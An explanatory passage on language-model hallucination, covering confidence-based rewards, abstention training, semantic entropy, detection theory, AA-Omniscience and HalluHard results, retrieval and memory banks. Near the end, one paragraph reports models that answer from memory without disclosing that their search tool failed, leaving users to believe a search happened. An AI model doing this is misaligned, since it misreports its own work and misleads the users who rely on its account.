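*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to state their confidence with each answer. The reward is a score of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that states 10% confidence earns 0.01 on average, while one that states 90% loses 0.63. This training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary rewards made calibration worse. The user or the surrounding system can then choose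 a confidence threshold, so developers don't have to fix one during training.

The rewards in *K2-Horizon* are more lenient. On a question with a reference answer, the model gets 1 for a correct answer, 0.25 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above 25%. On a question labelled "[IDK]", it gets 1 for abstaining and 0 for any answer. If the model can't tell which type of question it faces, abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of an "[IDK]" label exceeds 3/7, or about 43%, even if the model is certain of its answer.

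The K2 team used these rewards on about 7,500 prompts to train one of five specialist versions of its largest model. It then merged the specialists' weights and fine-tuned the merged model on example answers. The next table shows the model's results at these stages on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published rates.

| Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
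|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 64.9% | 11.6% |
| Specialist trained to abstain | 23.8% | 60.4% | 15.8% |
| Merged model | 24.5% | 49.2% | 26.3% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 23.0% | 19.5% | 57.5% |

Wrong answers fell by more than two-thirds, while correct answers fell by only half a percentage point. A model can therefore hallucinate much less without learning more facts.

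The reward contributed little to the drop in wrong answers. Training the specialist lowered the rate of wrong answers by fewer than 5 points, while the final fine-tuning lowered it by about 30. The 36-billion-parameter K2 model was trained without reinforcement learning and still answered only about 25% of the questions wrong. The fine-tuning data covered many skills besides abstention, so these figures don't show which examples reduced the wrong answers. Part of the gain may also come from practice with the test's format, because the K2 team generated its abstention examples using AA-Omniscience's own prompt.

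After this training, about 46% of the largest model's full answers were still wrong. An error rate that high is unsurprising when the reward favours answering whenever the model's confidence exceeds 25%.

### How a model might detect its own ignorance

Rewards can teach a model to abstain at the right times only if it can detect a difference between answers it has learned and those it has not. One such difference is consistency across repeated attempts. A model that has learned a date well tends to repeat it, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, uses this pattern to detect hallucinations from repeated samples alone.

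Comparing the exact words would be misleading, because "3 July" and "July 3rd" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the sampled answers by meaning and then compute

H = −Σ p(m) × log₂ p(m),

where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. Suppose a model gives the same date ten times in three different wordings, used four, three and three times. The entropy of the wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is 0. Ten different dates would give a semantic entropy of 3.32 bits.

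Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If most of the pages about the tuner copied the same misprint, a model may repeat the wrong date every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues say that their method detects arbitrary errors, not ones that a model has learned consistently. Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. Ten replies to "Name a French city" could name ten different French cities, which would also score 3.32 bits. Generating ten answers instead of one also takes much more computation, although R-Tuning's version without reference answers does this only while preparing the training data.

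Signs of ignorance also appear in a model's internal activity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns in this activity that distinguish names the model can recall facts about from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the pattern for familiar names made the model invent facts about unknown people, and strengthening the one for unfamiliar names made it refuse questions about famous people. The patterns therefore help to cause invention and refusal as well as predict them.

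*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines questions about a person by default, but recognising the name suppresses this response. The model can recognise a name without being able to answer the question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. A question about a piano tuner called John Browning might cause the same problem, because the model would recognise the name from the gun designer. Calderon and colleagues' recall tests suggest that this happens often, since models could fail to recall facts about subjects they had clearly stored.

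Developers can also train a separate classifier to read a model's internal state. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Azaria and Mitchell that was trained on sentences labelled true or false and did significantly better than methods based on the model's output probabilities. Karbasi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models are poor at spotting errors in other models' answers without reliable outside feedback.

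### Why detecting errors takes examples of errors

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether an automatic detector could identify hallucination using only true statements as examples. Their setting resembles Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, but replaces candidate languages with possible worlds and valid strings with true statements. The detector can check whether a statement is true in any given world and whether the language model can produce it. After each example, it must output whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and from some point on this output must always be correct.

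There is a proof that a hallucination detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if an algorithm can identify the real world from the examples given to the detector. Gold and Angluin's results therefore rule out a detector for most interesting lists.

One direction of the proof is simple. Once an algorithm has identified the real world, it can detect hallucinations by comparing the model's statements with that world's truths. For the other direction, an algorithm that has a hallucination detector can treat each candidate world as a language model and run the detector on it. The detector eventually rejects every candidate that contains a false statement, and the examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a true one. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the real world.

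True examples can be insufficient for detecting hallucination. Suppose a bridge either stands forever or collapses after some day, and a model claims that it is standing on every day. An adversary shows a detector true statements of the form "the bridge was standing on day n", and the detector must eventually settle on whether the model hallucinates. If the adversary keeps repeating the statements for days 1 to 100, the detector must eventually classify the model as hallucinating, because the bridge may have collapsed after day 100. The adversary can then reveal day 101, day 102 and so on until the detector changes its verdict, and then start repeating again. If the adversary continues this forever, its statements cover every day and the model's claim is true, but the detector never settles on a verdict.

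The example Karbasi and colleagues give is wrong, though the mistake doesn't affect their theorem. They say that no detector exists for a list in which world 1 contains all the whole numbers, world 2 the multiples of 2, world 3 the multiples of 3 and so on. But the smallest number in each world is that world's number (7 in world 7, for example), and the adversary must eventually reveal it. An algorithm that always guesses the smallest number revealed so far will therefore identify the world, so by their theorem a detector does exist.

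Labelled errors make it possible to detect hallucination for every countable list. The detector checks whether the model can produce any statement labelled false. In the bridge example, labelling "the bridge was standing on day 101" as false is enough to show that the model hallucinates.

However, this guarantee assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a label, and a complete set of labels would already answer every question. The guarantee also sets no limit on how long detection takes. A labelled error is most useful when facts follow a rule, as in the bridge example, where one label rules out infinitely many worlds. Birthdays follow no such rule, so labelling a wrong one rules out only one date for one person.

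The theorem means that even a perfectly clean collection of true statements is generally not enough to determine whether a model hallucinates, so curators should spend part of their budget on collecting and labelling the model's wrong answers. R-Tuning does this by marking questions as "unsure", and a reward does it by penalising wrong answers. The filter in *K2-Horizon* loses this information because it discards incorrect attempts.

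### How often current models answer wrongly from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Abstaining counts as 0, which makes the score equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule at t = 0.5.

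The company's "hallucination rate" is easy to misunderstand. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. This rate can differ greatly from the share of the model's answers that are false, as the last column below shows.

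| Model and edition | Accuracy | Answer rate | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67.2% | 93.4% | 72.6% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68% | at least 90% | 69% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59% | at least 63% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| K2-Horizon 375B, original | 23.0% | at least 42% | 25.3% | 19% | 46% |
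| GPT-5.6 Luna, original | 42.7% | at least 95% | 92.6% | 53% | 55% |

The original figures for Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for the K2 model and GPT-5.6 Luna from *K2-Horizon*. The last two columns follow from the published scores, as do the v1.1 hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 and the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon. The approximate answer rates are minimums because they leave out partly correct answers.

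On the original test, K2-Horizon's hallucination rate was about a third of Fable 5.1's, but its full answers were wrong much more often. Its rate was lower because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer. However, it couldn't answer far more questions than Fable 5.1, and it still answered many of them wrongly. A model that abstained on everything would have a hallucination rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier leaderboard, at 1%.

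The measure can also get worse as a model learns more. In Artificial Analysis' results, Claude Opus 5 answered 87.8% of the questions and got 61% of all questions fully right, so about 27% received an answer that was wrong or only partly correct. This share was slightly lower for Fable 5.1, at 26%. But Fable 5.1 also had fewer questions that it didn't get fully right, so wrong or partly correct answers made up 80% of those questions, compared with 69% for Opus 5.

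Fable 5.1 answered a larger share of questions than its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the share of questions answered wrongly also rose, from about 22.0% to 23.8%. The two increases cancelled out, so the overall score didn't change.

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the v1.1 test with a score of 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1. Per 100 questions, it gives about 9 fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 and about 17 fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good, which means the user would act on an answer that is only about 35% likely to be correct. Gemini 4 Carbon is better for anyone who needs more confidence than that.

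Scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the test launched in November 2025. The v1.1 edition is harder because the company removed questions that had become too easy, yet the best score is now 54. Some of the improvement comes from abstention alone. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 56% and a score of 16, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% and a score of 33. Wrong answers must therefore have fallen from about 40% of the questions to 22%, with no gain in correct ones.

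Models do about equally well on the public and private questions, so training on the published questions can't explain these scores. Errors in the reference answers are harder to rule out. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an error rate of even 1% in the reference answers would be a sizeable part of Gemini 4 Carbon's 5%.

Developers now have some commercial reason to reduce guessing. In the latest version of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience accuracy contributes 10% of the total and the non-hallucination rate 5%, as Sebastian Raschka explains. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong raises its total by answering another question only if its chance of being right is above 77%. For a model with 20% right and 20% wrong, the threshold is 43%. The stronger model's threshold is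 higher because it has fewer questions without a right answer, so each extra wrong answer raises its hallucination rate more.

### Unfamiliar kinds of question

The case for abstention depends on a model applying it to questions unlike those in its training examples. There is some reason to expect this, because a model that learns to abstain when its possible answers conflict can use the same signal in any subject. Zhang, Diao and colleagues found that R-Tuning carried over to datasets they hadn't trained on, and that training on several tasks at once helped. Damani, Puri and colleagues also found better calibration outside their training tasks.

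However, a question can be unanswerable for reasons other than a gap in the model's knowledge. "When did Edison invent the telephone?" has a false premise, but Edison's name would trigger the model's internal signal for a familiar name, which encourages an answer. A question about next year's election winner has no answer yet. A question about "the bridge" may not specify which bridge.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise when to abstain, using *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of questions that are unanswerable for various reasons. Larger models were hardly better at this than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse at it by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. This is probably because such training usually rewards correct final answers and uses only problems that have one.

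These results are consistent with R-Tuning's, which mostly came from testing whether a model had learned a particular fact. But they mean that a low error rate on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that a model handles ambiguous questions or false premises well. The "[IDK]" examples in *K2-Horizon* cover some of these cases, since they include questions that lack a date or a specific product. A curator who wants a model to abstain in all these situations should include examples of each.

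Training examples can also make a model abstain too often. If it learns to decline every undated question about a current policy, it may refuse to state a speed limit that hasn't changed for decades. Filtering can have a similar effect. When Becker and colleagues removed claims that a model couldn't recall, the model declined to write anything about half of the people in their test.

Suppose the model in the earlier 100-question test recognizes what it knows imperfectly, so that it abstains on 20% of the 60 familiar questions and guesses on 20% of the other 40. It now gives about 46 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, instead of 57 and 3. At t = 0.75, its score falls from 48 to about 18. Most of that loss comes from the eight guesses, but the unnecessary abstentions also lose about 11 correct answers. No single threshold suits every use, because losing correct answers matters more in a quiz,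 where a mistake is harmless, than in a question about a drug dose.

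## Looking the answer up when the question is asked

A model that replies "I don't know" avoids giving a false answer, but the correct answer may still exist in a register, a newspaper archive or a web page published that morning. Retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) by engineers, means fetching documents when a user asks a question and answering from them. Most major chatbots can do this by searching the web.

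### From question to cited answer

Suppose the piano tuner's name is Edith Marsh, and a user asks when she was born. A system with a search tool goes through five steps, and each one can fail.

1. The model decides whether to search and writes a query. It may answer from memory because the name seems familiar, or leave "piano tuner" out of the query and get results about other people with the same name.
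2. A search engine compares the query with its index. Some engines match words, while others turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest. The page with the birthday may not be in the index at all.
3. The system selects a few results for the model to read. The right page may be eleventh on a list that the system cuts off at ten.
4. The model reads the selected text. It may mistake the date of Marsh's wedding for her date of birth, or fill in a missing year from memory.
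5. The model writes an answer with citations. It may cite a page that doesn't exist, or a real page that doesn't give the date.

If each of the five steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time. In practice, a model can recover from some failures by searching again with different words.

Some tests isolate the fourth step. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has models summarise a passage and measures how often the summaries include something the passage doesn't support. The best models eventually scored so similarly that the company introduced a harder set of passages.

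### One page can be enough

Retrieval removes the need to store every fact in the model's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models stored facts efficiently only after about 1,000 exposures to each, but a search engine can find a fact that appears on just one page. It can also find "Edith Marsh tunes the pianos at the opera house" whether the user asks about Marsh or about the opera house, so the reversal curse matters much less. Questions that combine two facts become easier, since the models Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt stated the facts.

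The page a model looks up can also be newer than its training data. A model whose data end in September 2023 can say that Paris hosted the Olympics more recently than Tokyo if it looks up the answer.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released separate tests of answering from memory and answering with a search tool. These are some of the accuracy figures in *The FACTS Leaderboard*:

| Model | Questions answered from memory | Questions answered with search |
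|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of search. But among the eight highest-ranked models, the gap between the best and worst scores was 46 percentage points from memory and only 24 with search. A model that recalls facts poorly can still be good at looking them up.

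When a model looks up answers in a collection of documents, gaps and errors in that collection matter more than those in the training data. A curator has to decide how broad to make the collection. A hospital could limit searches to its current treatment guidelines, which would keep out outdated advice but leave most other questions unanswered. The open web covers far more, but anyone can publish on it.

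Correcting a searchable collection is easier than correcting training data, because the change takes effect at the next search without retraining the model. However, errors are just as hard to recognise in either one. Wikipedia's contradictions, for example, can reach a user through search as easily as through training. A citation lets the user check where a date came from, but it may also make a misprinted date look more trustworthy.

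### How much search helped in a hard test

*HalluHard* (February 2026) tested models with and without web search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each with two follow-ups. The models have to cite a source for every factual claim.

The researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled up to five claims from every reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per field. A second model, GPT-5-mini, searched for each cited source, read it in full where possible (including PDFs) and judged whether it supported the claim. For coding, the same model judged whole replies and counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained even one invented package, import or function call.

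Under these rules, a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the rates are probably higher than the share of false claims.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
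| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2, which was run in its reasoning mode. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus 4.5 on coding, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also counted how often a cited source didn't exist and how often the source didn't support the claim, although the second count includes nearly all the claims with invented sources. Subtracting the invented sources from the total hallucination rate gives this breakdown for research questions:

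| Model | Source doesn't exist | Real source doesn't support the claim | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the invented sources for both models. The share of claims that misused a real source fell only by half for Opus 4.5 and barely changed for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 still improved somewhat, since it cited real sources more often with search, and the proportion of those citations that failed to support the claim fell from about 66% to 49%.

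One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract can cite it correctly and still be wrong about its results. *HalluHard* also reports that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably explains much of Claude's advantage, since Claude may have chosen more sources that it could read.

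Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation, which suggests that models treat their own earlier text as evidence. The coding conversations were an exception, with hallucination falling over the three turns, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower.

A smaller experiment used 350 short questions to compare how models answer questions about obscure things and invented ones. Models often abstained when asked about an artwork or paper that didn't exist. They hallucinated more about real but little-known works, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations, possibly because they had seen just enough about these works to guess. A model that decides for itself when to search may therefore skip the search for the rare facts that most need one.

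#### More recent figures

Developers have since replaced both models with much stronger ones, so these rates are out of date. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the announcement that these figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then changed back. OpenAI attributed such changes to differences of a few percentage points between evaluation runs and set-ups, which are as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate.

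Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. The 4.2% therefore can't be compared with the 30% for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Because the test deliberately uses difficult cases, it shows the newer model's improvement better than it shows how often either model errs in ordinary use.

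### When the search finds nothing useful

A search engine nearly always returns something, even if the question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied how this affects whether models decline to answer. They collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a detail, such as whether "What is the capital of Georgia?" meant the country or the US state.

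Nine models answered with and without a search tool, which by default searched a copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the share of correct abstentions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The paper gives these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting values.)

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the fall in abstention. Among the other eight, correct abstentions fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. More seriously, the models attempted about half of the unanswerable questions whether or not they could search. They did worst on questions with missing details, where they abstained only 22% of the time with search.

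When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. The average cost of a correct response also doubled, from 382 units to 765. The researchers counted one unit for each token a model wrote, a quarter of a unit for each token it read and 500 units for each search.

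Poor abstention can greatly increase a system's errors. For example, a system might be asked 1,000 questions, of which its collection can answer 800. If the search finds the right page for 90% of those, the model has what it needs for 720 questions. If it reads 95% of the pages correctly, it gives 684 right answers and 36 wrong ones. It has no useful page for the other 280 questions. If it abstains on half of them, about as often as the models in the experiment did, it gives another 140 wrong answers. Perfect reading would prevent only 36 of the 176 errors, while abstaining on 90% of the 280 questions would prevent 112.

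#### Incomplete, irrelevant and wrong text

Incomplete text can lead a model to make up the missing details. If a search result says that Marsh "celebrated her birthday in June" and the year is on another page, the model may add a plausible day and year and cite the result for the full date. A system can reduce this risk by opening the whole page rather than just the excerpt, as long as the model can read the page's format.

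Irrelevant text can also make a model less willing to abstain. Xie and colleagues found that noisy search results made unnecessary searching worse, and that the problem grew over several turns of conversation. Models abstained more when the results included evidence that the question couldn't be answered. A curator can help by adding pages that document what isn't known, such as an archive's note that a town's birth records burned in a fire. The researchers also tried changing the queries and the retrieved documents, which solved only part of the problem.

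Wrong text is harder to deal with because a model that follows its source will repeat the error. If several pages disagree, the model has to judge which is more reliable. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web searches return conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Models such as GPT-4.1 got almost none of the hardest set right. The researchers chose those questions for their difficulty, so the result shows that poor search results can lead a model to wrong answers, but not how often this happens.

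The search tool may also be unavailable. If a model then answers from memory without mentioning the problem, the user is left believing that it searched. OpenAI tested this by giving models tasks that needed a search while the tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

### A separate memory for rare facts

Another approach is to keep rare facts in parameters, but separate them from the parameters that handle language and general skills. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, attached a large bank of memory parameters to a small "anchor" model. Their method works as follows:

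1. A program sorts 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by similarity of content, divides each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeats this until there are four levels, with 65,536 clusters at the lowest.
2. Clusters get their own blocks of memory parameters, with larger blocks for broader topics.
3. During training, each document activates only the blocks for the clusters it belongs to. The model predicts the next token using the anchor and those blocks.
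4. When a user asks a question, the system uses its text to choose the blocks in the same way.

Most of the bank stays in storage. In one design, the first three levels have 16, 256 and 4,096 blocks, with relative sizes of 256, 64 and 16, and the fourth level is empty. The whole bank is therefore 16 × 256 + 256 × 64 + 4,096 × 16 = 86,016 units. A question needs one block from each of the three levels, or 336 units, which is 1/256 of the bank. For an anchor with 160 million parameters, the system fetches 18 million of the bank's 4.6 billion parameters.

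Adding small blocks at the fourth level quadrupled the bank to 18.7 billion parameters but increased the amount fetched by only about 1%. With a fixed anchor model, this raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks that require specific knowledge from 39.1% to 40.1%. The largest banks in the experiments had about 21 billion parameters.

In the main comparison, on the same seven benchmarks, the 160-million-parameter model scored 34.1% alone. With 18 million fetched parameters it scored 40.3%, close to the 40.9% scored by an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. Training the small model and its memory bank together took less than 1.7 times as much computation as training the small model alone.

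The benefit was greatest for rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements and divided the elements into five groups by how often the training data mentioned them. A model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right in the rarest group of about 24 elements. With about 10% more parameters from memory, it got 83%. Pouransari and colleagues attribute the improvement to less forgetting, because a memory block for chemistry changes only when the model trains on similar text.

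Even the rarest elements appear on many web pages, so these results may not extend to a fact that appears on only one. A memory block is also a set of parameters rather than a list of facts, so nobody can look up Edith Marsh's birthday in it, and a model can't cite it as a source. If the date is missing, the model can still guess. The benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the extra memory makes such guesses rarer.

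Separate memory gives a curator more control than an ordinary model does. Developers can add blocks for new material after pretraining or remove blocks linked to particular data, though the experiments on removal are preliminary. They can also combine the memory with document retrieval, which improved the results further.

### Questions that no search can answer

A search can't find a fact if no record of it survives, as with Marsh's birth date if the only record burned in the fire. But a failed search doesn't prove that no record exists, so a system should report only that it found none.

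Questions with false premises are difficult to answer by search because few people write down things that nobody doubts. A search for the number of eggs that tigers lay will find pages about tigers and pages about eggs, but perhaps none stating that tigers don't lay any. The most useful page states that a tiger gives birth to two to four cubs, and the model has to detect that this contradicts the user's premise. In Xie and colleagues' tests with search, the models did so or otherwise abstained on 61% of such questions.

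Other questions have answers that no document states, so the model has to infer them. Comparing the ages of two companies takes only two lookups. To find out how many of a million companies opened on a Tuesday, a model would need a million dates, far more than the top ten search results would provide. A program that queries a complete database could count those companies in seconds.

Documents can supply the premises for a new mathematical proof or a new explanation of an experiment, but the model has to do the reasoning. Models can be very good at this. Forlini reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. But there is no published source to cite for a new conclusion, so a citation check like the one in *HalluHard* would count it as a hallucination even if it were correct, and the only way to verify it is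 to check the reasoning.
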